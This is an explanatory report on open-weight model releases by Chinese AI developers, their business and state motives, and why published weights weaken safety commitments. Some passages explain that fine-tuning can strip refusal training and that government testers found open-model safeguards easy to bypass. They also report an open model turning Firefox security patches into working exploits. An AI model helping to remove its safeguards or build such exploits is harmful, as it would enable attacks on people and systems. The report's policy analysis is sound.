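# Open-weight releases by Chinese AI developers and their safety commitments

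## What an open-weight release is and which Chinese developers make them

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer has posted its trained parameters online for anyone to download. Most of China's leading AI developers now release their strongest language models this way. Most leading American companies keep their best models on servers they control, though OpenAI and Google publish some open models. Developers in both countries also make safety commitments, which are public, voluntary promises about how they will manage the risks of what they build. Publishing a model makes these promises harder to keep, because the developer gives up most of the tools it could later use to manage those risks.

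### Weights, apps and APIs

A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm uses large amounts of text to adjust the weights until the model can predict and then generate language. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that the weights hold much of what the model has learned. With a modest amount of code, anyone who has the weights can run the model.

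People outside the company can't get a closed model's files. They use the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), a paid connection between their software and a model running on someone else's machines. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), treats openness as a gradient, from models that no outsider can reach to models that anyone may download under varying licence terms. It reserves "open-weight" for models whose weights people can freely download, use and modify. Most developers that publish a model's weights also sell API access to it.

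Downloading a model is much easier than running it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the flagship of the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than a home computer can handle. Only about 104 billion of the parameters are active at each step, which reduces computation but does little to reduce storage. So most people who want to use a model this large go to a host, a company that runs published models on its own servers and sells access. A well-equipped desktop can run smaller models such as Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, whose 27 billion parameters take up about 27 gigabytes at one byte each. Size is also a temporary barrier, since models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the best systems within a year or less, according to an August 2025 estimate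 in *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by the research group Epoch AI.

### Refusal training and fine-tuning

After its main training run, a model will continue almost any text, including a request for working malware. Developers therefore add refusal training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests. On their own servers, they can also filter requests and answers, monitor for suspicious behaviour, and ban accounts. These server-side safeguards work only while the model runs on machines controlled by whoever applies them, but refusal training changes the model's weights, so anyone who downloads them gets it too.

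Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. Ordinary uses of fine-tuning are harmless. Singapore's national AI programme, for instance, built a model for Southeast Asian languages on top of Alibaba's Qwen, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). But fine-tuning on examples of a model complying with dangerous requests can remove its refusals. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found the safeguards on open models easy to bypass because nobody controls access, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

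Developers can also take measures inside the weights that are harder to reverse. One is data filtering, or leaving dangerous material out of training so that the model learns less of it. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot cut hacking data before it published K3.1 Pro.

### Why open-weight is not open source

Chinese officials and companies usually call these models "open source". People's Daily acknowledges that for AI the phrase mainly refers to open weights. Ordinary open-source software comes with code that people can read, change and use to rebuild the program. A weights file is more like a compiled program. People can run it and alter it, but they can't see how the developer made it or rebuild it themselves.

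According to Lv's *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* (2026), a fully open-source model would usually come with its training data, complete source code and an account of the training process. Hardly any developers, in China or elsewhere, publish that much. Moonshot went further than most with Kimi K3, K3.1 Pro's predecessor. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) lists the weights, a technical report and key training infrastructure among what it released, but not the training data. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* argues more generally that public availability does not necessarily amount to meaningful openness.

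The distinction matters for safety because outsiders can test what a published model does but can't inspect what went into it. If a developer reports that it filtered its training data, outsiders can do little to check beyond probing the model for the missing knowledge. James Landay, a Stanford computer scientist whom Scientific American interviewed, worries that such models might "phone home" with users' data. That danger seems smaller for the weights alone, which are a file of numbers and can't send anything, than for the software around them or for a model that acts as an agent with network access.

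### Why nobody can take a release back

Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026. Suppose the company had learned in August that criminals were using the model to break into hospital networks.

If K3 had been closed, Moonshot could have searched its logs for the accounts involved and banned them. It could also have added a filter for that kind of request, retrained the model and moved every user to the new version at once. In the worst case, it could have switched K3 off.

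With the weights public, each of those steps fails. The criminals run their copy on their own machines, or on ones they rent, so Moonshot has no logs to search and no account to close. It can publish a corrected model, but the criminals have no reason to replace the copy they already have. It can also delete the original from Hugging Face, the platform where most developers post their models. That stops new downloads from that page, but people who already have copies can keep using them and upload them elsewhere.

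Moonshot has replaced K3 with K3.1 Pro, and the independent testing company Artificial Analysis now has a notice on its *Kimi K3* page that the model is deprecated and that readers should consider the newer release. The weights are still available to download, and 11 providers still sell access to K3. Each host decides for itself whether to drop a model or add its own filters, and a user with enough hardware doesn't need a host.

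Derivative models are changed copies of an open-weight model that other people make. Hugging Face counted more than 170,000 models built on Qwen by autumn 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the platform's report. If Alibaba found a dangerous flaw in one of its original Qwen models, it could not fix the copies.

Developers and testers do not always know at release what a model can do. On 29 October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working one-click attacks before users received the update. It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 per release. Z.ai can restrict such requests only on its own API.

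This permanence is a large part of the appeal. A company that runs its own copy keeps its data in-house and doesn't lose the model if a supplier changes its prices or withdraws it. But any control that depends on restricting access to the weights has to be applied before they are uploaded, whether it is a developer's own decision or a state rule such as the export controls China proposed in October 2026.

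### The developers

More than a dozen Chinese organisations release powerful models openly, by Meinhardt and colleagues' count. Nine companies matter most here.

DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou, released its R1 model in January 2025. R1 was so good and so cheap to run that news of it caused Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, to suffer the largest one-day loss of value in US stock market history. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, has the broadest range of open-weight models. Its Qwen team publishes models in many sizes, and developers have built more derivatives of them than of any other model family. Alibaba did not release the weights of its largest models, called "Max," until August 2026.

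Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. Axios reported in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that developers in blind tests preferred Kimi K3 to every leading American model for building web interfaces. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, makes the GLM series. Its GLM-5.2 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking tasks when AISI tested it in mid-2026. MiniMax, another startup, makes the M2 and H3 models. MiniMax and Z.ai announced plans to list on the stock market around the end of 2025.

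The large internet companies have adopted open release in different ways. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, put DeepSeek's model into its own products before it opened up its own work. TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) reports that Tencent has since published its flagship, Hy4, under a licence that permits commercial use and modification. Baidu, the search company, openly released its Ernie 4.5 family in June 2025, although its chief executive had been among China's loudest advocates of closed models. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is the most selective of the nine. It publishes components, such as a coding model and a tool for operating screen interfaces, and competes mainly through its app Doubao, which passed 100 million daily users in December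 2025.

Xiaomi, best known for phones, started training its own models after strong open models made that affordable. By April 2026, its MiMo V2.5 Pro was tied for first among open-weight models in Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026).

The table lists the main releases by the date their weights became public, as far as available records show. The dates for late 2025 come from Epoch AI's database of models.

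| Weights public | Release | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | Meinhardt and colleagues |
| June 2025 | Baidu Ernie 4.5 | Meinhardt and colleagues |
| 6 November 2025 | Moonshot Kimi K2 Thinking | Epoch AI |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek V3.2, Z.ai GLM-4.7 | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | Moonshot Kimi K2.6, Xiaomi MiMo V2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro (preview) | Artificial Analysis |
| June 2026 | Z.ai GLM-5.2 | AISI |
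| 27 July 2026 | Moonshot Kimi K3 | Xinhua |
| 13 August 2026 | Alibaba Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B (first open Max model), DeepSeek V4 Pro (official version) | Lv |
| By mid-October 2026 | Z.ai GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI |
| By 5 November 2026 | Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro | TechNode |
| 20 November 2026 | Tencent Hy4 | TechNode |

The newest flagship models could be used through an API for about two weeks before their developers released the weights. Kimi K3 was available through Moonshot's API on 16 July, eleven days before its weights. The gap was about twelve days for K3.1 Pro and sixteen for Hy4. During this period, outsiders can test the model while the developer can still decide not to release the weights.

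### How far the open models trail

The gap between the best open and closed models roughly indicates how long a new capability stays under a developer's control. The gap is wider in the newest independent figures than it looked in the summer.

On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index, which combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were then about a week from release, scored 46. The best models with weights already public, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 32, according to 杨 (2026), *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 65 according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. If K3.1 Pro still scores 46, it trails Fable 5.2 by 19 points.

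Version 5 of the index widened the gap from 3 points to 12 before any new model came out. Artificial Analysis had moved 60% of the index onto tests with private questions or hidden answers, and had given more weight to long practical tasks. Private questions can't leak into training data, so one possible explanation is that public tests had overstated open models' ability. Another is that open models are weaker at long tasks. The index changed both things at once, so it can't separate the two explanations, but *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, supports the first. It puts open models 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

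Other estimates in months are lower. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Hugging Face estimated two to five months in a report of 1 December 2026, using a composite leaderboard, according to 凤凰网. The private-test figures are probably the better guide to what models can do in practice, since a developer can't tune a model to questions it hasn't seen.

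The gap between open-weight and closed models has been measured directly for hacking, where the safety stakes are most concrete. In July 2026 AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a closed model from four months earlier on narrow tasks, and as one from seven months earlier on longer simulated attacks. AISI's earlier internal tests had shown a lag of six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. On 16 October Epoch AI put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on its cyber index. These are different tests of different models, so the figures don't show that the gap is widening again.

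The next few months will test these estimates. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. If open-weight models lag by six to seven months, they would reach that level in October or November 2026, though a jump that large may take longer to match.

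## Why Chinese labs publish their weights

Training a leading open-weight model costs around $200 million in 2026, according to an estimate cited in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a discussion document from the Indian think tank Takshashila. Once the weights are published, anyone can copy them for free. Companies that publish their weights expect to gain more than they give up. Their reasons matter for safety because a lab whose business depends on publishing will lose business if it holds a model back.

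### Winning users and developers

Giving a model away is a quick way to get people to build on it. A programmer can download a small model and have a prototype running the same day without signing a contract or paying the developer.

Kotasthane and colleagues cite a study of 100 trillion tokens (fragments of text, often short words) by OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models. It found that Chinese open models' share of usage rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% by late 2025. Qwen has overtaken Meta's Llama as the most downloaded open model on Hugging Face, with more than a billion downloads in total, though downloads are a loose measure of use because automated systems often fetch the same files many times. Qwen is also the base for over 200,000 derivative models and about 40% of new language-model derivatives on the platform. Hugging Face's own count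 is lower, presumably because it defines derivatives differently.

In an August 2025 interview that Kotasthane and colleagues quote, Moonshot founder Yang Zhilin said that opening Kimi K2 did not improve the base model but could help the company find more customers downstream. His example was a startup that wants a legal agent and trains one on top of K2 with its own tools. Hugging Face points out that Baidu also has its own AI chip and programming framework, so developers who adopt its models may end up using those too.

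Foreign users are especially attractive because the Chinese market is less lucrative. Fortune (2026) quotes one observer who argues that the white-collar work AI can do is worth far more in rich countries, where salaries are higher, and that demand in China is "cheaper and smaller".

### Customers who distrust a Chinese API

A bank in Frankfurt might refuse to send its documents to a server in Hangzhou, however low the price. If the weights are public, the bank can run the model on its own machines or pay a German host to run it, and the Chinese developer gains a user it could not have gained otherwise.

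There are signs that this works. Kotasthane and colleagues cite a July 2026 report that Indian companies are switching to Chinese models, with one investor saying startups cut their costs tenfold. Data security is a worry inside China as well. A Chinese reseller of AI services told 腾讯科技, for *38美元，DeepSeek算了一笔赚钱的账*, that firms with such concerns have begun running models privately.

But the bank pays its hosting company, or no one if it runs the model itself, and the developer gains only reputation. Distrust also returns when the product is an agent, because an agent needs passwords and permission to act for its user. For this reason, Kotasthane and colleagues expect that Chinese labs may struggle to sell agents abroad.

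### Letting others supply the computing power

Chinese labs are short of advanced chips, partly because of US export controls. Publishing a model's weights lets hosts elsewhere, some with better access to Nvidia's chips, run the model on their own hardware.

The best-known statement of the shortage comes from Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, who spoke to investors for about four hours while the company was raising outside money for the first time. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek’s Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence* dates the talk to 20 May 2026. A transcript leaked on 23 July, according to Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026), and spread across the Chinese internet as a PDF. Momentum Works published an English translation of selected questions and answers. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the transcript when Zhang reported on it in *DeepSeek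 Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* says Liang was reportedly so angry about the leak that he paused a new funding round, which suggests that the transcript is genuine.

Wu (2026), in *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng’s Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point*, translates Liang as saying that Chinese developers were two years behind but "did it with a twentieth of America's compute". Zhang reads the same remark as a comparison between DeepSeek and the leading American companies. The two-year figure was rough either way, since Liang also put the lag at six to twelve months and at twelve to eighteen months in the same passage. According to the minutes, DeepSeek's own stock of chips was equivalent to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series processors, and most of it had arrived in the previous two months.

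Kotasthane and colleagues accept that chips are scarce but deny that this explains why Chinese labs publish their weights. They point to reports of idle computing capacity at Chinese cloud companies. They also argue that if scarcity were the cause, only companies with few chips would publish, but Alibaba, which has the most chips, publishes the most.

That pattern is less consistent than they suggest. ByteDance also has a lot of computing power and is the most selective of the big developers, and Alibaba kept its largest models closed until August 2026. DeepSeek now charges twice as much at busy hours as at quiet ones, as a company short of machines would. Still, Liang told the investors that demand, not computing power, would limit sales to businesses. He gave the shortage as a reason why DeepSeek trains smaller models than it would like, but not as a reason for publishing them, so saving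 on serving costs looks like a side benefit.

### Undercutting closed rivals

When several hosts sell the same model, each has to price it close to what it costs to run. Customers of OpenAI or Anthropic can then compare their bills with that price. Kotasthane and colleagues call this commoditising a competitor's core product. The open model only has to be good enough for most commercial work.

In August 2026, Artificial Analysis estimated that one benchmark test cost an average of 3 cents with DeepSeek's V4-Flash, 86 cents with Kimi K3, $1.86 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $3.15 with Claude Fable 5 (김, 2026, *딥시크 'V4-플래시', 1회 테스트 비용 43원⋯글로벌 AI 중 가장 낮아*). V4-Flash also scored at least nine points below Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on the index at the time.

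Chinese founders have been fairly open about this motive. In March 2024, before Moonshot had published anything, Yang said that a company with the leading model would probably be irrational to give it away, and that laggards might do so to stir things up. After K2 came out, he called open release a mix of technical belief and market tactics. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, says of Chinese companies, "They cannot win on a closed-source basis, so they share."

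A cheap closed API would also put pressure on rivals, so low prices alone don't explain why labs publish their weights. Publishing adds a commitment, because once the weights are out, hosts can keep selling the model even if its developer raises prices or disappears. But the closed companies show little sign of damage so far. According to 智东西's *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Information, Anthropic took in $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and expected its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service) to rise from 40% in 2025 to 63% in 2026.

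### Reputation and recruiting

In a 2024 interview, Liang said open source was "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and that contributing to it earned DeepSeek respect. Z.ai also cares about its standing abroad. In a November 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Z.ai's director of product, Zixuan Li, discussed why Chinese AI companies seek recognition from Silicon Valley's opinion leaders.

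The respect a lab earns from open releases can help it raise money. DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in its first outside funding round, including 20 billion yuan from Liang himself. The round valued the company at about $54 billion before the new investment, even though it was losing money. Open release does not explain the whole valuation, but DeepSeek had spent almost nothing on winning consumers, and most of the world knew it through an open-weight model.

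There is weaker evidence that labs publish their weights to recruit researchers. Publishing lets researchers show their work to the whole field, which many of them want. But when Liang told investors how he keeps his staff, he talked about a shared vision, free time for research and share options. He called the stability of his team DeepSeek's only core interest. ChinaTalk noted that the dangers of very capable AI never came up in the four-hour session.

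### How a lab earns money from a free model

DeepSeek releases its models under the MIT licence, which lets companies run them commercially without paying. ChinaTalk reasons that DeepSeek's business income must therefore come from API sales. Liang told investors that publishing the weights has no effect on this business. He said that running a large model well is hard and running it cheaply is harder, so most customers would rather pay someone else to do it. DeepSeek sets prices to recover the cost of its equipment in about ten months.

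Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that free models create demand for the computing power that Alibaba rents out, whereas companies that only develop models struggle to make money from open source. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 34% in the year to the September 2025 quarter. Developers building on Qwen account for some of that growth, but how much is unclear from the total.

DeepSeek has published enough about its costs for readers to calculate whether its API business is profitable. On 20 October 2026 it released DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model. According to 龙 in *DeepSeek开源推理框架，社媒测算推理毛利率或超95%*, it also disclosed that one cluster of machines processes 155 trillion tokens a day, which brings in $38 per chip per hour at off-peak prices.

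Franzen (2026) gives those prices in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*. A million tokens cost $0.003 for cached input, $0.15 for new input and $0.60 for output. Cached input is text that the servers have already processed and stored, such as the files that an agent rereads at every step. Zephyr, an investment researcher whose estimate 龙 reports, assumed that 97% of the tokens are cached input, 2% are new input and 1% are output. On that mix, a million tokens earn

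0.97 × $0.003 + 0.02 × $0.15 + 0.01 × $0.60 = $0.0119.

The average price is slightly more than a cent per million tokens, and half of it comes from the 1% of tokens that are output. At 155 trillion tokens a day, one cluster would bill about $1.85 million. A chip earning $38 an hour makes $912 a day, so the cluster would contain about 2,000 chips. This is only an inference from an assumed mix of tokens, because DeepSeek has not said how many chips or clusters it has, as 快科技 notes in *DeepSeek把核心商业秘密也开源了* (2026).

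Zephyr put the cost of a chip at $1.50 to $6 an hour, which would leave a gross margin of 84% to 96% if customers paid list price for every token. 腾讯科技 calls the $38 an hour a theoretical billing figure. In its more cautious case, a chip costs $10 an hour all in, and a host has to bill about 26% of that theoretical output to break even.

DeepSeek's earlier account had the same weakness. In early 2025 it reported daily serving costs of $87,072 and theoretical daily revenue of $562,027, which would be a profit of 545% on cost. The News International's *DeepSeek boasts 545% daily profitability potential* reports DeepSeek's caveat that its actual revenue was substantially lower. ChinaTalk later treated the 545% as actual profit.

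DeepSeek's actual revenue was more modest, at about 475 million yuan ($71 million) from January to July 2026, according to 智东西. One fully billed V4.1 Flash cluster would earn that in 38 days. The gross margin on API sales was 82.9%, close to the bottom of Zephyr's range. The company-wide margin was 44.6%, probably lower because DeepSeek also runs a free chatbot.

### When a host charges less

The American host DeepInfra sells access to DeepSeek's older model V4-Flash, using the same weights as DeepSeek. In early August 2026 DeepSeek charged $0.14 per million tokens of new input and $0.28 for output, and on 17 August it raised its prices sharply. DeepInfra lists $0.09 and $0.18 on its *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* page, about a third below DeepSeek's early-August prices. But DeepInfra charges $0.018 for cached input, about six times what DeepSeek charged in early August.

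Which seller is cheaper depends on the job. The table compares an agent that mostly rereads stored text, using Zephyr's mix, with a job that has three parts new input to one part output. Yuan prices are converted at 6.72 to the dollar.

| Seller of V4-Flash | Agent rereading stored text (cents per million tokens) | New text (cents per million tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, early August | 0.9 | 17.5 |
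| DeepSeek off-peak, from 17 August | 1.8 | 33 |
| DeepSeek peak, from 17 August | 3.7 | 67 |
| DeepInfra | 2.1 | 11 |

DeepInfra is cheaper for new text in every case, but DeepSeek is still cheaper for agents off-peak, even after its price rise. According to 腾讯科技, DeepSeek published most of the DeepInfer software but left out the full caching system, so other hosts get the weights without the software that makes rereading text so cheap.

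A customer who moves to DeepInfra pays DeepSeek nothing. If DeepSeek matched DeepInfra's lower price, it would take longer to recover what it spent on training, a cost DeepInfra doesn't have. Suppose a model cost $200 million to train and a chip costs $6 an hour to run. If each chip brings in $38 an hour, $32 is left after running costs, and a fully billed cluster of 2,000 chips would pay back the training cost in about 130 days. If DeepSeek cut its prices by a third and sold no more tokens, about $19 would be left per chip-hour, and payback would take about 215 days.

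Hosts can't cut prices indefinitely either. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, more than doubled its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 but still lost $626 million because of high depreciation and interest costs on its chips. Liang also told investors that customers barely reduce their use when prices double, which would give DeepSeek some room to raise prices. But on 10 September, less than a month after the price rise, DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, which costs about a third less off-peak than V4-Flash on the agent mix. Hosts may sell that model too.

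### Distillation and the cost of a model

A lab risks less by giving away a model that was cheap to make. American officials argue that Chinese labs have kept costs down by copying. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

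Training on a stronger model's answers would mainly save money on data. Developers need large numbers of good worked examples, and experts are expensive to hire. Liang told investors that such data costs as much in China as in the United States, that DeepSeek couldn't afford to buy it on the American scale, and that half of its core researchers were labelling data themselves. A stronger model's answers can replace some of that work for the price of API calls, but not the chips needed for the main training run.

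Some evidence suggests that Moonshot has done this. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. Kotasthane and colleagues report that K3 sometimes identifies itself as Claude, and that researchers found Kimi K2's tool use resembles one Claude model's more closely than Claude models' tool use resembles each other's. Text written by Claude is now common on the internet, so neither finding proves deliberate distillation, though the second is harder to explain as an accident.

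Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). In the same article, a US official said that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Even with distillation, these models aren't cheap to produce. Kotasthane and colleagues cite DeepSeek's figure of $294,000 for training R1, but that covers only the last stage, which turned an existing DeepSeek model into R1. Research and failed experiments usually take more computing power than the final run. DeepSeek spent about 11 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) on AI infrastructure in the first seven months of 2026, about nine times what it spent in all of 2025.

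### Revenue that lags behind use

The main evidence against the strategy is that Chinese labs have won far more use than income. Despite Chinese models' nearly 30% share on OpenRouter, DeepSeek's revenue was $71 million in seven months, while Anthropic's was about 160 times as much in three. DeepSeek's reported figures don't separate foreign customers from Chinese ones, so they don't show how much revenue comes from abroad. The comparison is also unfair in that OpenRouter's customers can easily switch models and probably care more about price than most businesses do.

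DeepSeek's revenue in the first seven months of 2026 was about ten times its revenue for all of 2025. In mid-July, The Information put its annual revenue rate at $400 million to $500 million. Both figures can only be right if most of the seven months' revenue came near the end. But DeepSeek still lost about 715 million yuan over the period, and its infrastructure bill was more than twenty times its revenue, so for now its investors are paying for the models it gives away.

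### Which explanation fits best

Kotasthane and colleagues offer five explanations for open release. Chinese models cost little to make, they bring China prestige, and they weaken American companies that sell closed models. The state and its banks can absorb the losses, and free models create demand for Chinese cloud services, chips and energy equipment.

The first and fourth explain how Chinese companies can afford to publish, but not why they would want to. DeepSeek's infrastructure bill also weakens the first. The fourth fits DeepSeek badly because Liang himself made the largest single contribution to its funding, although a national AI investment fund also invested. Prestige matters to founders, as Liang's remarks about respect suggest, but it matters more to the government.

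The evidence is strongest for the third and fifth explanations, which apply to different companies. Moonshot's founder has described open release as a way for a company that is behind to gain customers and unsettle the leaders, and DeepSeek's prices fit that account. Alibaba's cloud business can earn money when people use its free models, and its chairman has said that this is why the company releases them. Either explanation could be true even if the strategy has not yet worked. The Takshashila paper also says little about foreign distrust, which is a simpler reason for a Chinese company to let customers run its models themselves.

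These motives make it hard for one lab to withhold a model's weights when its competitors don't. If Moonshot kept a risky model closed, developers who wanted free weights could switch to Qwen or GLM, and Moonshot would lose the users it hopes to attract by publishing. Withholding weights would be easier if fewer labs were competing, or if the government restricted all of them at once. Kotasthane and colleagues expected such restrictions to begin around late 2028, but China's proposed export controls could bring them sooner.

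## Why the Chinese state supports open models and what it fears from them

So far the Chinese government has mostly encouraged labs to publish their weights. Officials and academics expect open models to help Chinese chipmakers, supply the state's own offices, win influence in poorer countries and soften the effect of American chip controls. Officials also want AI to stay under control, which is hard to ensure when anyone can download and change the weights.

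### What the government gains

The Chinese government favored open technology before language models existed. In the early 2000s the Chinese Academy of Sciences started Red Flag Linux, a government-funded project to replace Microsoft Windows, as Luong (2026) recounts in *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The aim was to rely less on American software.

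Chinese AI chips have a similar problem. Nvidia's lead rests partly on CUDA, the software that most AI developers build on, so a rival chip needs good software of its own and popular models that run well on it. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called the AI Plus plan, backs new chips and the software around them. Neither goal mentions open models, but Cheung and Wang (2026) explain the connection in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*. When a lab publishes its weights, chipmakers can tune their hardware and software to the model directly. Liang Wenfeng told DeepSeek's investors that domestic products were "rapidly dismantling" the CUDA advantage, though he added that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. A lab could also share its weights with Huawei privately, so publication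 probably helps smaller chipmakers most.

Open weights also let the state run models on its own machines. At a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court in May 2026, Gu Lingyun, an AI scholar at Peking University, called open weights "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty". In a June 2026 article summarised by Cheung and Wang, Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, and Xu Lei argue that with a foreign closed model, data leaves the country, nobody in China can inspect the system, and the supplier can cut off service. A domestic closed model solves the first two problems but not the third. Cheung and Wang conclude that ministries, banks and the military need the weights to work offline and fine-tune on classified data.

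But a ministry doesn't need published weights to have its own copy. It could buy one privately, and a rule that kept weights inside China would leave this benefit intact.

Influence abroad depends on foreigners getting the models. In the AI Plus plan, the State Council describes AI as "an international public good" and promises to help countries of the Global South build their own capabilities. Zhang argues more bluntly that countries taking Chinese models will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it", which he calls "using technology to carry rules". That prediction may be wrong, because a country can download Qwen, run it on Nvidia chips and take nothing else from China.

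Advocates see open models as an answer to US chip controls because outside developers can make up for some of the computing power China lacks. Zheng Xiaolong of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argues that an open-source community secures technological autonomy while drawing on innovators worldwide. The shortfall in computing power is large. According to Luong, the four biggest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while China's major cloud providers spent less than $40 billion. Another estimate puts the Chinese figure as high as $98 billion.

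Washington also has no established way to stop published weights from spreading. Its January 2025 rule on AI exports covered the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published ones, and the government withdrew the rule before it took effect. Still, openness is only a partial answer, because volunteers can adapt and compress a model but can't provide the chips for the next big training run.

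### The two-loop argument

Luong argues that these gains reinforce each other in two loops. In the first, a lab publishes a model, developers adopt and improve it, and other labs build on their work. In the second, factories, logistics firms and robot makers use the models, and their operations generate data that nobody could collect from the internet. That data improves the next models, which leads to more use. Small models connect the two loops, because a factory can fine-tune one for a single task without the most advanced chips. Luong concludes that American chip controls slow the first loop but have little effect on the second.

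Much of the evidence that state support drove the growth of Chinese open models is correlational. Between 2022 and 2025 the number of Chinese open models rose from 32 to 337, while the American number rose from 213 to 622. Luong is right to say only that state funding and policy "correspond with" the Chinese growth. ChatGPT came out at the start of that period and set off a boom in both countries, and although the Chinese number grew tenfold, the United States added more models, 409 to China's 305. The timing also weakens the case that the state led the growth. Beijing had urged open AI platforms since 2017, but by Luong's own account its promotion of open models followed DeepSeek's success in early 2025. Officials may have been backing a strategy that companies had already shown to work.

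Some direct evidence supports the first loop. ByteDance fine-tuned one of Alibaba's Qwen models into a video-captioning model that became the most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025. DeepSeek also turned a Qwen model into a small reasoning model. In both cases, one company clearly saved work because another had released its model. But Luong doesn't show that such adaptation improves the original developer's next model, and Moonshot's founder said that opening Kimi K2 had not improved the base model.

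The evidence for the second loop is thinner. Luong's main example is a factory in Guangdong where camera data helped an AI system inspect products, cutting repair rates by 20% and saving more than a million yuan ($140,000) a year. Luong doesn't say the model was open or show that the factory's data improved a model anyone else uses. A factory owner has good reason to keep such data private. Z.ai's cofounder Tang Jie complained in April 2025 that China's good data was "fragmented and scattered", and Luong reports that Chinese law limits data sharing between the big apps and other developers.

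Adoption may also be too slow to support the argument. Microsoft estimated that 16.3% of people in China used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 28.3% in the United States, though Microsoft's coverage of China was weaker. A proper test would compare factories that adopted open models with similar factories that bought closed ones, but Luong cites no such comparison.

The government is acting as if widespread use will bring benefits anyway. The State Council wants the adoption rate of AI devices and agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

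### What officials have said about openness and control

The AI Plus plan, published in August 2025, devotes an item to open source. It calls on universities to give students course credit for open-source contributions and to count such work as an academic achievement for staff. It also directs officials to improve the security assessment and filing systems for AI. In January 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and seven other agencies published the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). The document sets a 2027 deadline for building a leading open ecosystem and calls for new open-source licences written specifically for AI.

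Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. He made four points in the speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026). He discussed open source under the first, on innovation, and control under the second, on risk.

| Source | On openness | On control |
|---|---|---|
| State Council, August 2025 | "Promote a thriving open-source ecosystem" | "ensuring that the development of AI is safe, reliable, and controllable" |
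| MIIT and seven agencies, January 2026 | a "globally leading open-source and open" ecosystem | "comprehensively enhance safety and security governance capabilities" |
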